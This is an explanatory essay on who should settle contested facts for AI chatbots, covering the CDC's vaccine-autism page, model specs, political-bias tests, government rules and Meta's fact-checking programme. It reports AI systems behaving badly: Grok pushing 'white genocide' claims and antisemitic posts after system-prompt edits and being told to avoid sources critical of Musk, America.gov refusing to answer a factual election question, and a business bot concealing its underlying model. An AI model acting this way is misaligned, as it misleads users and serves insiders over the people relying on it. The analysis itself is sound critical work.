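# Who should settle contested facts for an AI system

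## What a contested fact is and how an arbiter can be judged

Developers need correct answers to train and test AI systems, but people disagree about the answers to many questions. A *contested fact* is a claim that evidence could in principle settle, but on which informed people, institutions or large groups disagree. An *arbiter* is the person, body or procedure whose verdict a developer treats as the right answer. Developers can act as arbiters themselves or rely on professional fact-checkers, crowds of volunteers or panels of experts. Engineers call the arbiter's answers *ground truth* and use them to train and score models, whether or not the answers are correct.

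One such claim is that childhood vaccines cause autism. Decades of studies have found no link, and until November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told parents so on its website. The agency then rewrote the page. CNN's Koda reported that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had campaigned against vaccines for years, directed the change. In the new text, quoted by Axios (2025), the agency calls the statement that vaccines don't cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that studies have not ruled out the possibility.

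When a parent asks a chatbot the question, the developer can have trained it to answer no or to hedge. But "studies have not ruled it out" is almost word for word the CDC's new position, and hedges also affect readers. CIDRAP's *Words matter* describes an experiment with 2,989 US adults in which one group read the CDC's old text, another read the new one and a third read neither. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), the researchers' article in *Science*, reports that the hedged wording raised doubt and lowered people's intention to vaccinate. The experiment tested an agency's text, so the size of the effect for a chatbot's hedge is unknown, but there is little reason to expect no effect.

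A developer also can't avoid ruling on a contested fact by having its system refuse to answer. On 29 September 2026 the White House launched a chatbot, America.gov. When users asked that day about widespread fraud in the 2020 election, it answered that official assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". A day later it refused to answer the same question, saying it could not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It still corrected a claim about record inflation. Whatever the reason for the difference, treating inflation as a matter of fact and the election as a matter of opinion is an implicit ruling on the election.

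### Five kinds of dispute

Disputes differ in what it would take to end them, and an arbiter who is good at one sort can be useless at another.

The evidence on vaccines and autism is clear, but the public is divided. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,006 US adults within days of the CDC's change. Medical Economics (2025) reported that 52% sided with the statement that there is no link and 30% with the CDC's new position. Nearly three-quarters of Democrats chose "no link", compared with one-third of Republicans. Another vaccine study would probably change few minds. The arbiter's difficulty here is being believed. This may be less difficult than the party split suggests, because most people are unsure about the autism claim and not firmly attached to it, according to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty* (2025).

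Experts sometimes disagree. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) point out in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* that radiologists looking for malignant tumours in the same image can reach different conclusions, and that one radiologist may read the same image differently the second time. Asking more people would not settle the question, but a biopsy might.

Other disputes are open because events are still unfolding. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, gives the example of President Trump's statement that Iran's nuclear facilities "have been obliterated", which someone has to go and check. Until someone does, every verdict is provisional, and a model that learned from the first week's reports will go on repeating them. Models are also most likely to hallucinate (make things up) "when facts are still in flux", according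 to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a paper on using experts to evaluate AI systems.

Other disputes are about wording and thresholds. One claim in *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI models report the news, was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired. Experts had passed it as true, although some restrictions remained. Two people can agree on exactly which restrictions remain and still disagree about whether to pass that sentence. The same goes for claims that "most states say" something.

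The last kind is a value dispute phrased as a fact. "The UN Security Council is illegitimate" has the grammar of a factual claim. One can count the governments that hold this view, but the count won't show whether it is unfair for five countries to have a veto. Strictly speaking, this is not a contested fact, and an arbiter would be wrong to rule it true or false whatever the evidence. Wilde and colleagues first sort questions into factual and normative ones, then apply a different standard to each. The standard for normative questions is balance.

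A claim can move from one kind to another. Fraud in the 2020 election was an open question on election night. Official assessments then answered it, but the public remains divided.

### Where a verdict enters an AI system

The vaccine question can come up at five points in building a chatbot, and at several of them people may decide it without noticing.

- Selection of training data. Engineers choose the documents a model learns from. A copy of the CDC's site from October 2025 and one from December 2025 teach opposite lessons, and a filter that trusts government health sites lets both through.
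- Reward labels. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a *reward model* to predict those judgments and use its predictions to train the chatbot. A rater who prefers the hedged answer has taken a side. OpenAI used 40 contractors for this when it adapted its GPT-3 model, and Högberg and colleagues quote its researchers' own warning that the group was "clearly not representative" of the people the model would affect.
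- Answer keys. An *answer key* is the set of verdicts against which a test marks a model's answers. A model that repeated the CDC's new sentence could pass or fail, depending on who wrote the key.
- Ranking of retrieved sources. Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, and someone has to decide which come first. America.gov promises answers "only from official government sources", and its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, as Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, noted. With a design like that, an edit to one web page can change the chatbot's answer without any retraining.
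- Written behaviour rules. A developer can tell a model in plain language to stay out of some subject, and one such sentence governs every conversation.

Rules for judging sources also contain judgments of their own. Wilde and colleagues count Al Jazeera as state-controlled and the BBC as editorially independent. They use this distinction to score answers, but a developer who used it to rank search results would decide in advance whose account of a disputed event readers see first.

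### Error, legitimacy and capture

Three tests apply to any arbiter. The most obvious is *error*, which takes four forms: calling a false claim true, calling a true claim false, silence, and delay. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them. Wilde and colleagues built a test set in which 20% of the claims lacked support. An arbiter who called every claim true would be right 80% of the time but would miss every unsupported claim.

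An arbiter's *coverage*, the share of disputed claims on which it gives any verdict, should be measured separately from its accuracy. If one arbiter rules on 20 of 100 disputed claims and is always right, while another rules on all 100 and gets 15 wrong, the first is more accurate but leaves the developer to settle 80 claims some other way. Delay also does more harm here than on social media, where a late correction still reaches later readers. A verdict that arrives after a training run has ended doesn't affect that model until someone trains it again or overrides it by other means.

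An arbiter's verdicts depend heavily on how it treats unclear cases. The compiler of a widely used mushroom dataset, working from a field guide, grouped species of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones, which is sensible for deciding what to eat. The NewsBench raters used the opposite default, marking only clear contradictions "false" and everything else, including ambiguous claims, "true". The mushroom rule produces false alarms and the NewsBench rule lets some falsehoods through, so a developer who borrows either set of verdicts should know which default was used.

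An arbiter has *legitimacy* when people accept its verdicts even if they disagree with them, and have good reasons to. Those reasons concern who chose the arbiter, how it decides and how good its results are. The CDC shows that an arbiter can do well on one of these and badly on another. An elected president chose Kennedy, the health secretary who oversees the agency, which gives it a stronger democratic mandate than an AI company's policy team has. But its procedure was poor, because nobody consulted its career scientists about the new text, according to a Washington Post report that Axios cites. As for results, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that Kennedy's own research had still produced no evidence of a link by August 2026.

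Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, found that many paediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC as a trusted source. Yet half of the people in the Annenberg survey did not know which message about autism was on the agency's site, so some of them were probably still judging the agency by its old reputation. People's acceptance of a source can change well after the reasons for accepting it have grown weaker or stronger.

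*Capture* is control of an arbiter's verdicts by a party with a stake in them. It has four routes:

- Money. Offenhuber cites the case of Google, whose own models serve advertisers as the ground truth for how well their placements worked. Google also sells placements.
- Appointment. Whoever picks the head of a body picks some of its verdicts at one remove, as at the CDC.
- Pressure. The arbiter's members stay in place, but a lawsuit or a threatened budget makes certain verdicts expensive for them.
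- Coordinated participation. This works on arbiters that let the public in. If ten volunteers usually rate a claim and the majority decides, eleven accounts acting together can outvote them.

Outsiders often can't tell capture from ordinary maintenance. When America.gov stopped answering the election question, it was unclear whether the administration had changed the site's settings, and the White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated", The Straits Times reported. A captured arbiter may also be right about a given claim, but it would have given the same verdict if the evidence had pointed the other way.

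### What agreement between judges measures

A developer can seldom check an arbiter against the truth, since a developer who had the truth would not need the arbiter. What anyone can measure is whether independent judges give the same verdict. Raw agreement is the share of claims on which they do, and it flatters judges who mostly give the same answer anyway. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

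alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of claims on which two judges differ. For expected disagreement, put all their verdicts in a bag and draw two at random: it is the chance that those two differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Here are two fact-checkers who judge two batches of ten claims each:

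| | Both "true" | Both "false" | Split | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.62 |
| Second batch | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | −0.06 |

In the first batch, the bag holds ten verdicts of "true" and ten of "false". Two random draws differ with probability 0.53, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53, or 0.62. In the second batch, the bag holds eighteen verdicts of "true" and two of "false", so the probability falls to 0.19 and alpha drops just below zero. The checkers agreed on eight of the ten claims in both batches, but in the second they never agreed that a claim was false.

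Wilde and colleagues report an alpha of 0.83 when experts classified the type of source an AI model had cited and 0.39 when they judged whether a claim held up. Even the lower figure corresponds to raw agreement on roughly four claims in five, if the experts called about a fifth of the claims false.

Agreement between raters doesn't measure accuracy. Two raters who both looked up vaccines and autism on the CDC's site would have agreed perfectly in October 2025 and again that December, but their December answer would have been the opposite of their October one. Clearer instructions also raise agreement. Wilde and colleagues raised alpha for source type from 0.74 to 0.82 by refining their guidelines, which shows that experts could apply the rule more consistently but not whether the rule is good.

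Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean bad verdicts. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, on claims of which half are true. Any two of them agree on only 68% of claims, and alpha is about 0.36, but their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. This calculation no longer holds if the judges share a newspaper, a training manual or a party, because they then make the same mistakes.

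### Is every ground truth a human construction?

Högberg and colleagues argue that machine learning has no ground truth independent of human judgment, so if agreement can't certify a verdict, there are no judgment-free facts to check it against instead. Someone always decides which sources count, how to read an observation, which categories to record and who signs off, and different decisions would have produced a different ground truth. This is true even for photographs of Mars. One team trained a model to sort the planet's surface into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. When the team assigned the same pixels to 5 broader types, a new model scored 92%. The right set of labels depends on what the people planning a rover's landing need to tell apart.

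They add that more data would not remove these choices and that experts are not neutral instruments, since experts often contradict one another and themselves. They want dataset builders to document their decisions, to build several ground truths for the same problem and compare the results, and to treat a model's reliability as specific to a particular context.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that one construction is as good as another, and Högberg and colleagues' own examples count against that conclusion. A catalogue of fresh craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if there were images from before and after the impact. Högberg and colleagues observe that it probably labelled some fresh craters as not fresh, which can be a mistake only if there is a fact about when the impact happened. They also describe a model built on MRI data that earlier processing had made artificially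 easy. Its performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans, which were also a construction but a better guide to how the model would do in use. Offenhuber finds that researchers use "ground truth" both for the best available check against the world and for whatever the labellers labelled. The relativist conclusion comes from treating these two meanings as the same.

Both versions of the CDC's page are also human constructions. The old one reported what studies had found, and the CDC would have had to change it if large studies had started to find a link. The new one rests on what studies have not ruled out, and since no finite number of studies can exclude every small effect, almost no result would require the CDC to change it. A developer can likewise ask what finding would have reversed any arbiter's verdict.

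The advice to tie reliability to a context is harder to apply to a general chatbot. A landing team can specify what its terrain labels are for, but a chatbot's developer has to choose a ground truth for the vaccine question without knowing whether a worried parent, a student or an epidemiologist is asking.

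## How developers and governments decide disputed claims now

The company that builds a chatbot usually settles disputed facts itself. Its staff write rules for the model, have people or other models judge sample answers by those rules, choose which sources the model may use, and build automatic graders to check its answers. Governments now set conditions for the answers too, the United States as a customer and China as a regulator.

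### One claim, four decisions

Under the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, ChatGPT should answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support (OpenAI, 2025). If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, it should therefore answer no. On topics with multiple perspectives, however, it should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", and the Annenberg survey showed that acceptance does not match the evidence on vaccines. Somebody has to decide which rule applies to the parent's question, and that decision largely determines the answer.

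Annotators then label answers for reward, following the company's instructions. If those instructions put balance ahead of plainness, a hedged answer will rank above a flat "no". Developers also use models for this job. Anthropic has its chatbot, Claude, write training examples and rank possible answers according to the company's written principles, so it may be that no employee ever looks at the pair of answers about vaccines.

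OpenAI's rule doesn't name any reliable sources, so someone also has to decide whether the CDC's site is still one. An engineer who put the agency near the top of a search tool's source list in 2024 may never have reviewed that choice.

Finally, a grader checks the answers. OpenAI's grader for political bias penalises one-sided emphasis "in domains where multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". If the grader classifies vaccine safety as such a domain, it will mark down the answer that the rule for factual questions requires. None of these steps requires anyone at OpenAI to write down that vaccines don't cause autism.

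### What the companies have written

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Objectivity is still a strong default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not guess that they want one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new and old editions "philosophically and practically similar", so the 2025 wording is probably still a fair guide to how OpenAI wants its models to handle disputed facts.

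That wording rules out false neutrality on questions with no valid opposing view. It also treats refusing to answer as taking a side: "Refusing to discuss a polarizing topic or event is itself a form of agenda". In OpenAI's example, a user asks about Tiananmen Square. A polite refusal counts as a violation, and so does an answer that describes the square's architecture and parades but leaves out the massacre. By this standard, America.gov's refusal to discuss the 2020 election would also be a violation.

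But OpenAI's verdicts are only defaults. A business that builds on its models can have them argue against affirmative action, and the business's customers may not know. A business can also override the rule against lying. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business wants a bot called Fred to conceal that it runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI counts "I'm not sure" as the correct reply. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception, and in ChatGPT, customisation by outside parties must not introduce biases that would keep users from forming informed opinions. But a parent who asks about vaccines in another company's app may get that company's verdict instead of OpenAI's.

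*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic trains into Claude. Claude should withhold its opinion where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and speak plainly where the evidence is clear, even if the answer is unwelcome. If asked whether vaccines cause autism, it should therefore say no. But Claude has to judge which questions are which. The same is true of a character trait listed in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), under which Claude avoids partisan stances on issues "where I believe reasonable people can disagree". Claude's beliefs about which issues those are also come from training. According to another trait, it is not Claude's place to "push humans to challenge their perspectives", which is hard to reconcile with a plain answer when a parent is already convinced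 that vaccines cause autism.

OpenAI is also leaving more to its models. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the aim as "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". This is sensible, since no rulebook could list every disputed claim, but it makes it harder for an outsider to trace a wrong answer to a written rule.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published much shorter instructions for its chatbot, Grok. They form its *system prompt*, the text a chatbot receives before every conversation. In the spring of 2025 the prompt required Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". That July, Fortune (2025) reported, xAI added that Grok should "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and should not avoid "politically incorrect" views if they are substantiated. This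 is mostly advice about whom to distrust, and it doesn't settle the vaccine question. A sceptic of authority in October 2025 would have doubted a CDC that denied any link. By December the same sceptic would have had to doubt the agency's doubts.

### Two in-house tests of political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of their models' political bias in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI staff wrote about 500 questions for *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), five on each of 100 topics, worded anywhere from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. They also wrote reference answers to illustrate the Model Spec's idea of objectivity. A version of GPT-5 then scored models' answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a valid reason.

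GPT-5 scored about 30% lower (better) than earlier models, whose worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Angry liberal questions pulled the models furthest from neutral. Even the reference answers did not score zero. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show signs of political bias, but that figure is low partly because few questions are politically slanted.

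Anthropic tested six models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair were for the same sort of help, but from opposite sides, such as essays arguing for Democratic and Republican health policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers matched in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic still runs the test before each launch and has since reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

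| | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined fairness | OpenAI, in the Model Spec | Anthropic, in its list of ideal behaviours |
| What lowers the score | Any of five faults in an answer | Unequal help for the two sides |
| Main grader | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| What outsiders can inspect | Example questions, simplified grading instructions | All the questions and grading instructions |
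| Left out | Answers that use web search | Longer conversations, most non-US politics |

GPT-5, which OpenAI presented as its least biased model, came fifth of six on a test by its competitor Anthropic. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since GPT-5 ran without a system prompt and Claude ran with one. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's prompt to require neutral terms and no unsolicited political opinions. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the result.

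Neither test measures whether an answer is true. Equal treatment of the two sides is a reasonable goal for tax policy. But if a pair of prompts asked for the evidence that vaccines cause autism and the evidence that they don't, an accurate model would give one weak answer and one strong one, and lose marks for it. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate, but it scored only equal treatment, refusals and acknowledgement of opposing views. OpenAI's test allows for unequal treatment, because it penalises one-sidedness only where several "legitimate" viewpoints exist, and the grader decides which viewpoints are legitimate.

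The graders are not independent either. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a news article on OpenAI's test, objected that GPT-5 was grading GPT-5 and that outsiders can't easily evaluate the findings without knowing how OpenAI wrote and sorted its questions. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Much of that agreement could be chance. The six models passed about 90% of pairs on average, and two graders who each passed 90% at random would agree 82% of the time. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, would therefore be roughly 0.56.

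Some of the disagreement was about what fairness means. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Anyone can rerun the test with another grader, but they will still apply Anthropic's definition of fairness unless they rewrite the instructions.

### When someone inside changes the verdict

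On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X, including one about a baseball player's earnings, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk had made similar claims. In February, a South African court had dismissed the idea as "clearly imagined and not real". xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. It said the change violated company policy but didn't name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

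One person had changed Grok's verdict for every user on X without retraining the model. People noticed because the instruction was so clumsy that it affected replies about baseball. If it had affected only replies to questions about South Africa, it might have stayed in place for months.

An earlier change was harder to notice. VentureBeat reported that in February 2025, Grok 3's system prompt included an instruction to avoid sources that described Musk or President Trump as significant spreaders of misinformation. A user would have seen an ordinary answer with other sources. In a post quoted by the software developer Willison, Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed the change on an employee who thought it would help and had not asked anyone.

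The July 2025 change came from xAI's leadership. According to PolitiFact, Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised for weeks to overhaul it. xAI added the lines about biased media and political incorrectness over the 4 July weekend, and Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The timing suggests that these lines caused the posts, but xAI's own account quoted a different instruction, one praising Grok for not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text was missing from the prompt history xAI had published, although publishing its prompts had been one of the company's main remedies in May.

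Grok 4 replaced the offending version on 9 July and scored 96% on Anthropic's test that November. Such a test measures a model with one particular prompt, and the next edit to that prompt can make the score obsolete.

The closest parallel in 2026 came when America.gov suddenly stopped addressing the 2020 election. xAI explained after a day what had happened and which rule it had broken, but the White House gave no such explanation.

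### Governments as judges of accuracy

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma to keep out, so the neutrality requirement itself reflects a political judgment about which side's bias to guard against.

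The order contains no list of facts and no accuracy test. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that in October 2025 it still wasn't clear how companies could comply. The White House budget office issued guidance that December and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts for language models, collect documents such as usage policies and model descriptions, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles.

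The agency that buys the model judges whether it complies. If the vendor doesn't fix a violation within a reasonable time and the agency ends the contract, the vendor has to pay for removing the system. Vendors can meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations, so a vendor's own rulebook and bias test can serve as its evidence of compliance.

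The order doesn't bind chatbots sold to the public, and a later president could revoke it. But a company that sells much the same model to everyone has a reason to adjust it for all its customers. The demand to acknowledge uncertainty also gives the buyer considerable discretion to object to answers. Kennedy's health department could buy a chatbot that answers "no link" on vaccines and autism, then complain that it failed to mention what studies have not ruled out.

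China regulates chatbots offered to the public through its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion of state power, among other things. A draft required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version requires only effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability, which is a standard a language model can meet. Services that could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, so that the state can judge a model before most people have used it.

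A technical document from 2024 sets numerical thresholds for that assessment. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set and no more than 5% in another, which includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

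The 5% limit prevents a cautious developer from avoiding trouble by refusing everything political. On many official subjects, the model has to give an acceptable answer. The United States and China both say they require accuracy, and both let officials decide whether a model meets that requirement. The consequences of failing are more severe in China, where a vendor can't lawfully offer its chatbot to the public, than in the United States, where it loses the government as a customer.

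Governments can also influence the arbiters that developers might turn to instead. For example, the US administration put pressure on NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and Kennedy replaced the members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines.

### Should developers keep the decision?

The best argument for in-house decisions is that a chatbot like ChatGPT has to respond immediately and can't ask a parent to wait for a panel to meet. With its own rules, a developer can give some response to every question, which no outside arbiter can do. It can also correct those rules quickly. xAI, for example, could remove the instruction about South Africa as easily as someone had inserted it.

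Consistency is another advantage. If a developer took its health verdicts from one body and its election verdicts from another, it would adopt two different defaults for unclear cases. Users would get a hedged answer on one subject and a definite answer on the next, and they couldn't see why.

Accountability is clearer when one company decides disputed claims. When Grok went wrong, everyone knew which company to blame, whereas five outside bodies could have blamed one another. Some legal scholars want to go further and give developers a duty to tell the truth. But outsiders can hold a developer accountable only if they can see what changed, and in the February case the sign of the change was a source that didn't appear.

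The main argument against letting developers decide disputed claims is conflict of interest, which is most serious for claims about the developer, its owner or its industry. *ChatGPT's Self-Serving Optimism* points out that OpenAI quietly added a line to the Model Spec in September 2025 saying that technology has "consistently created more opportunities, abundance, and potential for growth". People dispute whether it has done so consistently, and OpenAI has a stake in the answer because it sells technology. To its credit, OpenAI tells its models to write a critique of OpenAI when a user asks for one, but that protects people who already want criticism more than people who ask a neutral question and take the first answer.

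xAI's instructions for Grok 4 in July 2025 had a similar problem. On questions about Grok's own identity or behaviour, they ruled that outside sources "cannot be trusted". xAI may well have wanted to stop Grok from repeating internet jokes about itself. The rule also excludes journalists' reports on a subject in which xAI has an obvious stake.

The scale of chatbot use makes these problems worse. A newspaper owner with strong views affects one newspaper, and readers can see what the others print. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually sees one answer. Consistency counts in the developer's favour, but it also means that millions of people get the same mistake.

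Developers have tried to involve the public. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes AI that more people can "help shape", and for an earlier edition OpenAI had about 1,000 people review proposed rules in pilot studies. But OpenAI decided what to do with their comments. Meta has gone further with its Oversight Board, which Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes as an institutionally independent body that hears users' appeals against the company's moderation decisions and sets precedents. An AI developer could set up a similar body for disputed answers. Meta can restore a deleted post, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time someone asks, so a successful appeal would have to change a rule, a source list or a grader to have any effect.

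## Professional fact-checkers

A developer that doesn't want to rule on disputed claims itself could use professional fact-checkers, who look for evidence and publish a verdict with their reasons. Some work for news agencies, such as Agence France-Presse (AFP), and others for specialist outlets, such as PolitiFact and Snopes in the United States. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has paid for such verdicts since 2016, through a programme that covered more than 100 countries at its peak. That programme is the best evidence of what happens when a technology company hands disputed claims to outside professionals.

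### Who decided what in Meta's programme

In early January 2025, PolitiFact rated as false a post on Threads, another Meta platform, which said that "22 states will not be certifying the election". Sanders and Catalanello (2025), in *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact*, explain how a post like this went through the programme:

1. Surfacing. Meta's software looked for possible misinformation, using feedback from users, the speed at which a post was spreading and the way people responded to it. During major news events it also searched for keywords.
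2. Choice. Each partner decided which claims to check, by its own editorial standards. Partners could also find claims by their own methods, according to De Facto, a French observatory of disinformation.
3. Verdict. The partner did its own reporting, from interviews, documents and public data, and rated the post. Besides "false" there were milder ratings, such as "partly false" and "missing context".
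4. Consequences. Meta added a warning label that linked to the partner's article, showed the post to fewer people and notified users who had shared it.
5. Matching. Meta's software looked for similar posts and attached the same fact-check to them.
6. Appeal. The author could dispute the rating, or correct the post and have the rating lifted.

The partners chose and rated claims, and Meta decided almost everything else. Only Meta could remove a post, and it decided how far a "false" rating reduced a post's reach. It has not disclosed the exact mechanism, according to Indicator, a publication whose reporter helped to launch the programme in 2016. Meta also exempted politicians, so a senator's Facebook post saying that vaccines cause autism would have got no label, even though a parent who copied it could have got one.

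Meta chose its partners from organisations accredited by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), whose members commit to non-partisanship and to openness about their sources, funding and methods. The IFCN belongs to the Poynter Institute, a journalism non-profit that also owns PolitiFact. Fox News' *Meta fact-checkers set to lose revenue, may shut down after Zuckerberg’s pivot* reported that the IFCN has also taken money from Meta, including a $1 million grant for work on climate misinformation. A developer who treats IFCN accreditation as a guarantee of independence should know about both ties, though neither shows that the network was lenient with anyone.

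An AI developer who licensed fact-checks would take over Meta's part of this work. The hardest task would probably be matching users' questions to fact-checks, because users rarely phrase a question the way a fact-checker phrased the claim. A fact-check that rates as false the claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme have expired doesn't settle whether most of them have. A system that uses it to answer that question will give a wrong answer and cite a reputable source for it.

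### How far fact-checkers agree

PolitiFact rates claims on a scale with six levels. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, drew a sample of 6,137 of its verdicts from 2007 to 2024, which divide as follows:

| Rating | Meaning | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing | 10% |
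| Mostly true | Accurate, but needs clarification | 15% |
| Half true | Partly accurate, but leaves out important details or context | 15% |
| Mostly false | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts | 15% |
| False | Not accurate | 31% |
| Pants on fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous | 13% |

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found that fact-checkers agree well on outright falsehoods but much less on statements in the middle of the rating scale. Lee and colleagues (2023) compared Snopes with PolitiFact and found that the two rarely contradicted each other directly, although they often used different labels.

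The definitions explain part of this pattern. A claim is "half true" if it leaves out important details and "mostly false" if it ignores critical facts. Two journalists can find the same omission and disagree about whether it is important or critical. PolitiFact gave "pants on fire" to the claim that a video shows Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic". A checker only has to establish what is in the video to rate that claim. PolitiFact gave "mostly false" to former vice-president Mike Pence's statement that US abortion law is closer to that of China and North Korea than to western Europe's. To rate that statement, a checker has to decide which features of an abortion law matter and how much.

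How often checkers agree also depends on where a claim belongs on the rating scale. Suppose each checker independently rates 15% of claims one level too high and another 15% one level too low. Two checkers would then give the same rating to a claim that belongs in the middle of the scale 54% of the time. For a claim that belongs at the bottom, equally skilled checkers would agree 75% of the time, because neither can rate it too low.

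Keeping only the claims on which two fact-checkers agree would give a developer a cleaner answer key, but it would mostly throw out claims from the middle of the scale, where a chatbot's users are most likely to need help. It would also leave in any mistakes that both fact-checkers make.

### Which claims get checked

Fact-checkers can be right about every claim they check and still mislead. Suppose that politicians in two parties each make 100 false statements. A fact-checker examines 60 from the first party and 30 from the second, and correctly rates them all as false. Anyone who counts the verdicts will conclude that the first party makes twice as many false statements. A test built from these verdicts would also check a model on twice as many false statements from the first party as from the second.

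The table above shows a different effect of selection. Three-fifths of PolitiFact's verdicts fall in the bottom half of the scale because journalists sensibly look into claims that sound doubtful. A model trained on the verdicts could learn that politicians' statements are usually false, which PolitiFact's figures don't show.

Fact-checkers also cover only a small share of claims. The full archive that DeVerna and colleagues collected has 24,611 claims from about 17 years, or roughly four a day. Meta's platforms had too many posts for most of them to be fact-checked, according to CBS News' *Mark Zuckerberg says ending fact-checks will curb censorship. Fact-checkers say he's wrong*.

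Archives of fact-checks contain too many easy cases because fact-checkers drop some of the hard ones. Indicator reported that journalists at AFP Factuel, the agency's French fact-checking desk, left some stories alone because they ran out of time and others because they couldn't find definitive evidence. Developers most need an outside opinion on claims that lack definitive evidence. A model that does well on an archive of fact-checks may therefore do worse on the disputes that fact-checkers gave up on.

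### What a fact-check does to a story's reach

*Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (2025), a study by Cagé, Gallo and colleagues led from Sciences Po in Paris, used these abandoned stories as a comparison group for similar ones that were fact-checked. One of the researchers worked as a fact-checker at AFP Factuel for 18 months from December 2021 and recorded the 944 narratives that the desk discussed at its daily meetings.

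They then compared how the circulation of the two groups changed over time. Cagé and colleagues found that fact-checking reduced a story's circulation on Facebook by roughly 8%. If unchecked stories fell from 1,000 shares a day to 500, for example, checked stories would fall to about 460. The whole effect came from stories that AFP rated "false", and milder ratings made no measurable difference. People also deleted posts in checked stories more than twice as often, and those whose posts appeared in such stories became less likely to share misinformation. So Meta's demotion of posts was probably not the only cause of the drop in circulation.

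Eight per cent is a small effect, but many people who shared these stories will never have seen the fact-check. De Facto cites a French experiment in which people who did see one shared 45% less false content. The comparison group may also make fact-checks look more effective than they are, because a rumour that nobody can disprove may circulate for longer than one that is easily refuted, with or without a fact-check.

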